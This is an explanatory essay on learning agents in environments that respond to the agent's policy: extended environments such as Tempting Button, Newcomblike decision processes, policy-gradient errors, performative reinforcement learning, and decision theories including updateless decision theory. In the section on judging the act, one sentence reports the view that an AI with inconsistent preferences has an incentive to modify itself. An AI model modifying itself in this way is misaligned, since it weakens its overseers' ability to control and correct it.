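| Rewards for a so far | Entry for a, learning rate 0.5 | Entry for a, learning rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +1, +1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −0.13 | 0.08 |

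The Q-learner now rates b above a and switches to b, while the copy still rates a above b and keeps choosing a. The Q-learner would then have to act against its own estimates to earn +1.

This problem is hard to fix by reprogramming the agent. Suppose a programmer makes the agent learn at half the rate in its settings. The environment then copies the reprogrammed agent and halves the rate in the copy's settings, so the copy learns at a quarter of the original rate. The agent still learns twice as fast as its copy. An agent is guaranteed the maximum reward only if halving the setting doesn't change what it does. This is true of an agent whose learning rate is 0, because half of 0 is 0, and of an agent whose program never uses the setting.

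Like running time, the learning rate is a property of the agent's program, not of its function from histories to actions. In the first version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues say that this environment requires a more practical framework than their formal definition. In the final version, they give a formula that assumes we can read and change a program's learning rate, and they are "intentionally vague" about what changing it means.

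### Self Recognition

In Self Recognition, unlike in the environments above, the agent sees the hypothetical situation that its reward depends on. Each observation encodes a statement such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1", and the agent gets a reward for correctly judging whether the statement is true. The environment can check the answer by running a copy of the agent on the observation 0.

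This environment comes closest to testing self-knowledge directly. To do well, an agent must have an accurate record of its own policy, or a way to work it out, and must use this to answer. A learning agent must also keep its answers up to date. If training changes what it would do on observation 0, an answer that was correct a hundred turns ago may now be false, and the agent may be punished for giving it.

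Some statements would have to be left out because neither answer to them is correct. Suppose an observation encoded the statement "If you saw this very observation, you would answer 'false'". Answering "false" would make the statement true, and answering "true" would make it false. This problem doesn't come up if every statement is about some other observation.

An agent that always answers "true" will be right about some statements by accident. It can't be right about all of them if they include statements that it would take other actions.

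### Limited Memory and False Memories

Two further environments change the length of the copy's history. In Limited Memory, the agent earns rewards for acting as it would if only the last n turns had happened. In False Memories, it earns rewards for acting as it would if additional turns had come before its real first turn. Alexander and colleagues say that such environments give the agent an incentive to remember incorrectly.

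I think this is slightly too strong. In Limited Memory, rewards depend on the agent's actions, not its memory, so an agent can store its whole history and still do well as long as it bases its actions only on the last n turns.

The agent must determine how its earlier experience affects its present choices. This is simple for a program that keeps its history as a list, because it can ignore all but the last n entries. It is much harder for a DQN, because every turn changes the same network weights and later changes build on earlier ones. To compute what it would do if it had started n turns ago, the DQN would have to train a fresh network on those n turns alone.

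To do well in False Memories, an agent must know how a different past would have changed it. A short memory helps here too. An agent that acts only on the last n turns gets the full reward once it has experienced n real turns, because the invented turns are then too old to affect the copy. Before that, the copy's last n turns include some invented ones, so it may act differently from the agent.

An agent that always takes the same action gets the maximum reward in both memory environments, as well as in Ignore Rewards, Reverse History and Incentivize Learning Rate. All five reward the agent for choosing the same action as a copy of itself, and every copy of this agent chooses that one action. Alexander and colleagues consider their examples far too simplistic to be good practical benchmarks, and they later combined two of them with CartPole, a standard control task.

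### Playing two roles at once

A copy can also play another character. In the first version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues describe Crying Baby, in which the agent is a parent who decides each turn whether to feed a baby controlled by a copy of the agent. The copy observes whether the parent has fed the baby, then laughs or cries. The parent gets +1 if the baby laughs and −1 if it cries. The copy trains on its own rewards, getting +1 when the baby is neither too hungry nor too full and −1 otherwise.

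To predict what the baby will do, the parent would have to ask what it would do if it were the baby, with the baby's experiences. This lets a short program describe an environment with a complicated second character, because the program takes the character's behaviour from the agent.

In the published code, "feed" and "laugh" are both action 0. An agent that always takes action 0 therefore feeds the baby every turn, and the baby always laughs. The parent gets +1 every turn, even though the baby gets −1 from the third feed onward because it is too full.

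## What ordinary learning algorithms do when rewards depend on the policy

The four learners' losses in Tempting Button are one case of a more general problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how learning programs behave when rewards depend on the policy as well as the agent's actions.

Bell and colleagues open with the example of a self-driving car that should arrive quickly and avoid collisions. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. Accidents presumably fall enough on careful days to make up for the longer trips, so careful driving looks better. The manufacturer then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, and start cutting them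 off and refusing them right of way. Trips now take much longer than on the careful days of the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying timid autonomous cars in this way.

The experiment compared days of careful driving with days of aggressive driving under one policy, which chose between them by a daily coin toss. It couldn't show what would happen under a policy of always driving carefully, because the other drivers respond to the policy.

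### Newcomblike decision processes

Researchers usually model an environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend, possibly with some randomness, on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues generalise this to a Newcomblike decision process (NDP), in which both may also depend directly on the agent's policy. The next state is T(s, a, π) and the reward is R(s, a, s′, π), where the policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. An agent's policy changes as it learns, and T and R use its current policy at each step.

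Extended environments have more access to the agent than NDPs do. An NDP can query the agent's current policy function, whereas an extended environment can query how the agent would act after arbitrary training (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021, *Pseudo-visibility*). Alexander and colleagues describe the NDP's hypothetical situations as ones that differ from the agent's real history only in the latest observation. Tempting Button fits this description because it only adds a button to the copy's latest observation. Ignore Rewards doesn't, because its copy has trained on a history in which every reward was 0 and may have learned a different policy.

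The rewards in an NDP can depend on the agent's action probabilities, which a single run of the agent doesn't reveal. Bell and colleagues point out that an environment with the agent's source code can always estimate these probabilities by running the code many times. With such estimates, a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. They call an NDP with this property continuous, and they assume continuity for most of their results.

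Game theorists could treat the drivers around the self-driving car as players, but would usually assume that each driver responds in their own best interest. An NDP allows any response, including an irrational one.

### Newcomb's problem as an NDP

NDPs take their name from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box holding $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both. Philosophers call taking only the opaque box "one-boxing" and taking both "two-boxing".

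Bell and colleagues use smaller rewards. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy one-boxes. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box always contains 5. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average, and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
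|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing in every row, but the policy's average reward increases with p, so the optimal policy always one-boxes. These averages don't depend on the philosophical dispute over whether one-boxing is rational.

In most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice with a fixed accuracy, and the agent has no way to randomise that the predictor can't foresee. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can model this version, because the contents of the box depend only on the action. A Q-learner would learn to one-box if the predictor were accurate enough. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, which can choose pseudo-randomly while others work out the probabilities from the systems' source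 code.

### What a value-based learner can converge to

Let q_π(a | s) be the true expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π, in an environment that responds to π throughout. A policy π is *strongly ratifiable* if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest q_π. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box, because two-boxing has the higher value under every policy.

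Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limiting policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often (their Theorem 2). They assume that the learner is greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability that it takes one of its highest-rated actions approaches 1. They also assume that if the policy converges, the learner's estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy.

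To prove this, suppose that under the limiting policy some action is worse than the best one by δ. The learner's estimates approach the true values, so from some point on, this action's estimate is at least δ/2 below the highest. A learner that is greedy in the limit then takes the action with a probability that shrinks to 0, so the limiting policy never takes it.

So no such learner can converge to one-boxing. The assumption about estimates is mild. Bell and colleagues prove that it holds in every continuous NDP for Q-learning and two related methods that keep their estimates in a table, as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. As the policy settles, so does the environment's response to it, and the learner is then in a nearly ordinary environment.

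Every continuous NDP has at least one strongly ratifiable policy (Theorem 3). To prove this, Bell and colleagues take any policy π and freeze the environment in its response to π. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has optimal policies. They then map each π to the set of policies that are optimal in the environment frozen at π. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some policy belongs to its own set. That policy is optimal in the environment frozen in response to it, so it is strongly ratifiable.

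A strongly ratifiable policy can be poor even when a better one exists. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game with a partner that draws its actions from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing a earns 2, always choosing b earns 1, and choosing a with probability 1/3 earns 2/3 on average. All three policies are strongly ratifiable. If the agent's policy is to always choose b, it gets 0 whenever it tries a, so its experience gives it no reason to change.

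The first theorem depends on exploration. If the agent stops trying some actions, its estimates for those actions can stay wrong forever, and only a weaker condition still holds. A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes in a given state have the same q_π, even if other actions are better. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one action in each state, and this includes always one-boxing.

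Bell and colleagues prove that when a learner's estimates are accurate only for the actions it keeps trying, any policy it converges to is still weakly ratifiable (Theorem 5). The proof is like the previous one. The learner keeps trying every action that the limiting policy takes, so it eventually learns those actions' true values, and it would drop the worse of two actions if their values differed. A learner could therefore settle on one-boxing, but only if it stopped two-boxing before it learned that two-boxing paid more.

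Some optimal policies fail even this test. Suppose action a₁ gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − ½)² and action a₂ gives −100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of choosing a₁. The policy's expected reward is p − 100(p − ½)², which is highest at p = 0.505. Under that policy, the reward for a₁ is still 1 higher than the reward for a₂, so a learner that tries both will move away from the policy.

### Problems in which the learner never settles

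A learner may never reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, an agent must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting the agent's policy. If the agent stays with probability p, Death is in Damascus with probability p and in Aleppo otherwise. The reward is 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, so the expected reward is 10(1 − p) for staying, 10p for fleeing, and 20p(1 − p) for the policy overall. Staying with probability ½ is the optimal policy and the only strongly ratifiable one.

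Many Q-learners use ε-greedy exploration, which takes the highest-rated action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise. If ε shrinks towards 0, such an agent almost always strongly prefers one city, so it can't converge to an even mix. The theorem allows convergence to no other policy, so the agent doesn't converge at all.

Continuity also matters here, because a ratifiable policy may not exist without it. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if the two are equally likely. If p is at least ½, fleeing is better and the agent should never stay. If p is below ½, staying is better and the agent should never flee. In both cases the agent should change its policy, so no policy is ratifiable.

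A softmax agent can come closer to an even mix. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is its estimate of the action's value and β is the temperature. A high temperature makes the agent choose almost uniformly at random, and a low one makes it almost greedy. Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents in an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to flee to Aleppo with probability 2/3.

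They set the temperature on turn n to n^−α, so that a larger α means faster cooling, and counted a run as converged if the agent valued fleeing at 5.5 or more after 5,000 turns. The true value of fleeing is about 6.7 under the ratifiable policy but 5 if the agent always flees. They did 20,000 runs for each α, in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 runs for each α, in steps of 0.005, between 0.5 and 0.55, where their graph has a kink. The agents converged reliably as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

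Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and one strongly ratifiable policy, to take each action a third of the time. The expected reward for action aᵢ is

π(aᵢ₊₁) + 4 · 13³ · π(aᵢ) · (π(a₁) − ¼)(π(a₂) − ¼)(π(a₃) − ¼),

where a₁ follows a₃, and the second term is 0 if any action has a probability below ¼. Near the even mix, the second term favours the actions that are already more likely. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, for example, the expected rewards are about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The learner then raises the probability of a₁ and moves further from the even mix.

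Theorem 6 establishes that, with probability 1, an agent's policy never converges in the Repellor Problem if the agent explores forever, uses the same learning rate for every action, and turns ever smaller differences in its reward estimates into noticeable differences in probability, as a softmax agent does when its temperature falls to 0. By Theorem 2, the even mix is the only possible limit. For the policy to reach it, the differences between the agent's estimates would have to shrink to 0. But once the policy is close to the even mix, the expected rewards differ by more than the estimates do, so each update tends to widen the total gap between the estimates. Randomness in the rewards keeps the estimates from staying exactly equal.

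Bell and colleagues suspect that much simpler problems have the same effect, but haven't proved it. In Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. An agent that always plays rock always draws, so it earns 0, the most any policy can earn. But this policy isn't strongly ratifiable, because switching to paper once would win while the opponent still played rock. Playing each move with equal probability is strongly ratifiable, but earns −3 on average.

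They conjecture that slowly cooling softmax agents don't converge in this game, and support this with five simulated runs. They also believe that even the long-run frequencies with which an ε-greedy agent plays rock, paper and scissors don't converge. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the agents kept switching between moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. These runs are much weaker evidence than the proof for the Repellor Problem, because they can't rule out convergence later.

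Learning algorithms do find the optimal policy in some of these problems. For example, in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based learners come to play each move a third of the time, which is optimal.

### Failing to converge is not the same as failing

An agent that can't converge to the optimal policy might still follow it most of the time. This can happen in Newcomb's problem when an ε-greedy agent estimates each action's value by its average reward so far, breaks ties in favour of one-boxing, and explores so rarely that its policy is almost deterministic. Bell and colleagues don't discuss this example.

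Suppose it starts by one-boxing and gets 10. When it first tries two-boxing, its policy is still to one-box, so the opaque box is full and it gets 15. It now rates two-boxing higher and switches. The opaque box is then empty, so it gets 5, and its average for two-boxing falls to 10. With the two actions tied, it goes back to one-boxing until it next explores. It then gets 15 again, which raises its average for two-boxing to about 11.7. It switches again and gets 5, and the average falls back to 10.

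The agent therefore two-boxes about twice for each time it explores. If it explores less and less often, it spends nearly all its time one-boxing, and its average reward approaches 10. Its policy never converges, because it keeps switching to two-boxing for a turn, so the theorem still holds. But if the same agent starts by two-boxing, it gets 5 a turn and 0 when it tries one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing indefinitely.

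Tempting Button has no such escape route. The calculation below isn't in either paper, but follows directly from Bell and colleagues' definitions if the buttons are truly random. We can write Tempting Button as an NDP with two states, "button" and "no button", where the next state doesn't depend on the action. At a button, pushing pays +1 and not pushing pays −1, whatever the policy is. Both actions lead to the same future on average, so for every policy π,

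q_π(push | button) − q_π(don't push | button) = 1 − (−1) = 2.

A strongly ratifiable policy must therefore push every button, even though the best policy never pushes. In Newcomb's problem, the value of two-boxing fell as soon as the agent adopted it, so the agent returned to one-boxing. Here the reward for pushing a real button stays at +1 however often the agent pushes. The penalty appears only in the buttonless rooms, where it is the same for every action, so the learner never counts it when comparing pushing with not pushing.

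The policy of never pushing is deterministic, so it is weakly ratifiable. A learner could stick to it if it started with a very low estimate of the value of pushing and never tried it. The ε-greedy agents that Alexander and colleagues tested kept exploring, so they had many chances to learn that pushing was rewarded.

### Why policy-gradient learners have the same problem

The theorems about ratifiability cover value-based learners, and Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods for future work. But A2C and PPO, which are policy-gradient methods, also did badly in Tempting Button. The standard derivation of these methods shows what goes wrong.

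A policy-gradient learner estimates how its expected return would change if its parameters θ changed slightly. The return depends on the whole sequence of states and actions, whose probability is the product of the starting state's probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) takes the logarithm of this product and differentiates it. The terms for the starting state and the transitions vanish "because they do not depend on θ". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same reason for leaving the transitions out. In an ordinary environment, the learner can therefore improve its policy without knowing how the environment works.

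In an NDP, transitions and rewards do depend on θ, because they depend on the policy. With one state and an action probability p, the full derivative has two parts:

change in expected reward = Σ (change in π(a)) × R(a, π) + Σ π(a) × (change in R(a, π)).

The usual estimate contains only the first sum, which measures what the agent would gain by taking one action more often if the environment kept responding to the old policy. The second sum measures how the environment's response changes with the policy.

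In Newcomb's problem, raising p shifts probability from two-boxing to one-boxing, so the first sum is 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5. Both rewards rise by 10 for each unit of p, so the second sum is +10. The true derivative is therefore +5, which matches the slope of the policy's average reward, 5 + 5p.

In Tempting Button, let p be the probability of pushing when there is a button. A quarter of the rooms have buttons, and pushing adds 2 to the reward there, which contributes +0.5p to the average reward over all rooms. In the other three quarters, the average reward falls by 2p, which contributes −1.5p.

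| | Newcomb's problem | Tempting Button |
|---|---|---|
| What p measures | One-boxing | Pushing at a button |
| Usual estimate | −5 | +0.5 |
| Omitted part | +10 | −1.5 |
| True derivative | +5 | −1 |

The estimate has the wrong sign in both problems, so each update makes the policy worse on average. Suppose the learner one-boxes half of the time. It expects a reward of 7.5, but one-boxing gives 5 on average and two-boxing gives 10, so it makes one-boxing less likely. Once it one-boxes only 40% of the time, its average reward has fallen to 7. One-boxing now gives 4 and two-boxing gives 9, so the next update goes the same way. The learner ends up two-boxing, with an average reward of 5.

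More data wouldn't fix the error, because averaging over more turns would only give the learner a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The sign error is also consistent with A2C pushing almost constantly, but it doesn't explain why PPO pushed less often.

### Assigning values to whole policies

One remedy is to compare policies instead of actions. In Newcomb's problem, a learner could one-box for 100 turns, two-box for 100 turns, and compare the average rewards, which would be 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. Bell and colleagues report that earlier researchers who studied such learners usually found that the learners converge to the best of the policies they consider.

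The difficulty is the number of policies. Two actions and 20 states already give 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies, and Death in Damascus requires a random one. Bell and colleagues mention policy evaluation networks, which learn to predict expected return from a description of the policy, so experience with one policy can inform predictions about others. They consider this a solution in principle but don't know how practical it is.

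Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies using infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some environments without probabilities, and it judges a policy by its expected reward in the worst of those possibilities.

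The agent has a finite list of candidate policies, including randomized ones. On each turn it computes the worst-case expected reward of each candidate, given how the environment would respond to that candidate, and picks the one with the highest value. It then draws an action from that policy, and the program passes both the action and the policy to the environment. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent records the reward it would have expected in them, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

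Aryal and colleagues tested the agent in a version of Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The transparent box contains 1, and the opaque box contains 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. For a predictor with accuracy α, the probability of this prediction is p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy therefore earns

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11),

so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is better below that. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 1. With a predictor that guesses at random, they earn 5 and 6. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the optimal policy for each accuracy and earned the corresponding reward. Aryal and colleagues report that it also found the optimal policies in the coordination game and both versions of Death in Damascus.

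But the agent's programmers gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to calculate, not learn. Because nothing about the environment was unknown, worst-case reasoning had only one environment to consider, and an ordinary agent that computed the expected reward of each policy would make the same choices. The experiment therefore supports comparing whole policies, but provides little evidence about the value of worst-case reasoning.

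A separate experiment tested worst-case reasoning in an environment that doesn't depend on the policy. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also has a chance of giving a penalty of 1,000. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that always take the action they rate highest. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy would get with full knowledge of the world.

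| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the losses that a Bayesian agent suffered when its expectations were badly wrong, but its caution reduced its reward when most worlds were safe. The current program handles only problems with a single state and a small set of hypotheses, so it couldn't run in Tempting Button, where the agent must distinguish rooms with buttons from rooms without them.

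### Performative reinforcement learning

Since 2023, another group of researchers has studied environments that respond to the policy, which they call performative reinforcement learning. Their examples include recommender systems that change what users want and route planners that change where traffic builds up. They write M(π) for the environment that results from deploying the policy π, and distinguish two goals. A *performatively stable* policy π is optimal in M(π) if that environment stays fixed. A *performatively optimal* policy earns the most reward when each policy is evaluated in the environment it creates.

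Performative stability is essentially the same as strong ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is performatively stable but earns 5, while one-boxing is performatively optimal and earns 10.

Most algorithms in this field use repeated retraining. They deploy a policy, find the best policy for the resulting environment, deploy that one, and so on. If we start with one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full and two-boxing would give a reward of 15, so the retrained policy two-boxes. The box is then empty, but two-boxing is still better, so the process stops at a reward of 5.

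Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier work for aiming only at stable policies, which can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount. Their algorithm estimates the full derivative, including the part that the usual policy gradient omits. It changes the policy slightly in two opposite directions and compares the returns of the two versions, each measured in the environment that responds to it. In Newcomb's problem, policies that one-box with probability 0.6 and 0.4 earn 8 and 7, which gives the correct derivative of (8 − 7)/0.2 = +5. In Tempting Button, policies that push with probability 0.6 and 0.4 earn −0.1 and +0.1, which gives a derivative of −1.

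With this method, the agent doesn't need to know why the environment responds as it does, but it must try out each altered policy so that the environment can respond. Chen and Huang prove that the method reaches a nearly optimal policy with a polynomial amount of computation if the environment responds smoothly to the policy and the agent visits every state often enough. They also add a bonus for random behaviour to the agent's objective, and the proof requires this bonus to be large compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. The resulting policy is nearly optimal for the objective with the bonus, and a large bonus may favour a more random policy than the one that earns the most reward.

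Most results on stable policies also require the environment to respond smoothly. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks what stability is possible without this condition if the agent may use a mixture of policies. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from the mixture, and the environment responds to that policy. The mixture is *globally stable* if no single policy would do better on average across the environments the mixture creates.

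In Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, the agent's reward depends on whether it randomizes once per episode or at every move. If it picks "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors" with equal probability and keeps to it for the episode, the opponent makes the same move, so every game is a draw and the agent earns 0. Any fixed alternative would average −3 across the three resulting environments, so the mixture is stable. An agent that mixes the three moves within each episode averages −3.

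In Newcomb's problem, however, a policy, even a randomized one, is stable only if it never one-boxes. If a policy one-boxes with probability p, always two-boxing earns 5p more on average in the environment that policy creates.

Mandal finds that in problems with more than one state, global stability can be impossible even for mixtures. He therefore introduces *local stability*, which evaluates alternative actions by how often the deployed policies visit each state, ignoring how an alternative policy would change those visits. For a single policy, local stability means that the usual policy-gradient estimate shows no possible improvement. Mandal gives an algorithm that reaches local stability however abruptly the environment responds, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T deployments. He also constructs a problem in which the agent can achieve local stability exactly, but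 every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

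## Whether it is rational to give up a sure reward for the sake of other circumstances

In Tempting Button, agents that never push earn the most, even though every push of a real button gives +1. The four standard learners kept pushing, but they didn't know the rules. An agent that knows the rules still has to decide whether to turn down a sure +1 because of what happens in other rooms.

### The counterfactual mugging

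The best-known version of this conflict is a thought experiment from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). A being called Omega, which can predict your decisions and never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin came up tails, and Omega now asks you for the $100.

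Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin comes up tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. Nesov also rules out the easy solutions. You first hear of the deal after the toss, so you couldn't have signed a contract that fines you $1,000 for refusing. You will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so even if there are parallel worlds, it came up tails in nearly all of them.

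| | Counterfactual mugging | Tempting Button |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent gives something up | Tails (50%) | Real button (25%) |
| What it gives up | $100 | 2 (−1 instead of +1) |
| When it benefits | Heads (50%) | No button (75%) |
| What it gains | $10,000 | 2 (+1 instead of −1) |
| Average net gain | $4,950 | 1 per turn |
| Number of rounds | One | Many |
| What the agent knows | All the rules | Its own history |
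| Source of the prediction | Unspecified | A copy of the agent |

Not pushing the button is easier to defend when the choice is repeated. Over 100,000 turns, an agent that never pushes will almost certainly finish near +50,000, and one that always pushes near −50,000. By contrast, someone who pays Omega after a single toss lands tails loses $100 and gets nothing back. According to LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of their environment. The forum also records Nesov's remark that the slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could be a reason to keep the money.

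Repetition can also give the agent an ordinary causal reason not to push. The copy's history includes the real agent's past actions, so a push today can change what the copy does tomorrow. For example, an agent might leave buttons alone until it has pushed one, then push every button after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the first real button alone is worth −1 + 9 × 0.5 = 3.5, and pushing it is worth 1 − 9 × 0.5 = −3.5. The earlier result that a strongly ratifiable policy pushes every button still holds, because it covers policies that depend only on the current room.

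But if the agent knows which room is the last, it has no such reason to hold back there. It will push in the last room whatever it did before, so holding back in the second-to-last room gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier room. The philosophical problem is therefore clearest in a final room, or for an agent whose later choices don't depend on its current one.

### Judging the act

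Causal decision theory and evidential decision theory both choose the act with the highest expected utility, but they calculate the expectation differently. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write s for a hidden state of the world, a for an act and e for what the agent then receives. Both sums run over the hidden states:

Causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s)

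Evidential: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

A causal decision theorist uses P(s) because an act under my control shouldn't change my beliefs about things it doesn't affect. An evidential decision theorist replies that if an act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, taking it is evidence about the state, even if the act doesn't affect the state. In Newcomb's problem, this reasoning favours taking one box.

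The evidential approach looks worse in another example from Everitt and colleagues. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and someone hands you a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and can't infect you, but it is evidence that you already have the parasite, so an evidential decision theorist doesn't pet it. Philosophers disagree about these cases. In a 2009 survey cited in the paper, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21.3% favoured taking one.

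In the counterfactual mugging, both theories lead to refusal. Once you know that the coin came up tails, paying can neither cause you to receive $10,000 nor be evidence that you will. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of either theory would still see the value of agreeing to pay if Omega asked them before the toss. It adds that an AI system with this inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

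Causal and evidential decision theory can recommend different actions in Tempting Button. Leaving aside any effect on the agent's habits, a causal decision theorist pushes. For an evidential decision theorist, a push also suggests that the copy will push too, which would mean less reward in later rooms. Suppose that leaving this button alone lowers the agent's estimate of how often it would push later by d. Its expected reward then rises by d in every later turn, which adds up to 9d at a discount factor of 0.9. Refusing gives up 2 in immediate reward, so it is worthwhile if d is more than about 0.22.

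Everitt and colleagues find that evidential decision theory extends naturally to a sequence of choices in two ways, because the agent can treat either its next act or its whole policy as evidence. In Tempting Button, updating on the whole policy makes the case against pushing as strong as possible, since a policy of never pushing guarantees that the copy won't push. Updating on the policy doesn't help in the counterfactual mugging if the agent also updates on the coin having come up tails, because a policy of paying then only loses $100.

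### Judging the policy

An agent that pays Omega has to give weight to the heads outcome even after seeing tails. Wei Dai proposed a way to do this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), about five months after Nesov's post, going by the dates in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Others later named the idea updateless decision theory.

Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output. The world is a program that may call S in several places. For each possible output, S computes what would follow throughout the program if it returned that output for X, then picks the output with the best expected result. It never sets the probability of any branch to zero. Extended environments fit this description closely because they are programs that call the agent.

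He writes the counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If S returns "give $100" when Omega asks, the AI ends with $0 on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the AI ends with $100 either way. Paying is better even if Omega predicts imperfectly, as long as it makes Omega more likely to predict payment by over one percentage point, because 1% of $10,000 is $100. Omega could also run a different program in place of S, as long as it always gives the same output.

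McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formalises a later version that chooses a whole policy at once. Before receiving any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of the outcome E if the algorithm implements f, and U(E) is its utility. It then follows the best mapping whatever input arrives. In Tempting Button, the best mappings never push, so the agent leaves a real button alone, even in the last room.

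An updateless agent can still learn. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an AI draws balls from an urn containing five red and five white balls, and states the probability of red before each draw. The mapping with the best average score gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so after one red ball it gives 4/9, as ordinary updating does. The two approaches differ when the agent's output in one situation affects what happens in another, as it does in the counterfactual mugging.

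The agent also needs probabilities for the situations it is not in. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of one half in Nesov's calculation come from, given that you knew nothing of the coin until Omega told you about it. A comment under Nesov's post adds a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability r and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − r) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × r. Paying is better only if r is below about 33%. Under the theory, even someone who has just met Omega should take No-mega into account, because ignoring it would be the kind of updating that the theory avoids.

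Tempting Button is easier in this respect, because the agent can estimate the share of rooms with buttons by counting.

### The possibility of being the copy

Even a causal decision theorist may have a reason not to press the button. The copy sees exactly what the real agent would see in a room with a button, so an agent that sees a button can't tell whether it is the real agent or the copy. If it is the copy, its action sets the real agent's reward.

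In each turn, exactly one of the two faces a button, and this is the real agent with probability ¼ and the copy with probability ¾. A push by the real agent raises the reward by 2, and a push by the copy lowers it by 2. The expected effect of pushing is therefore

¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1,

so a causal decision theorist who reasons this way doesn't push. The two terms match the two parts of the policy gradient in Tempting Button, and a learner that uses only the first acts as if it were certain to be the real agent.

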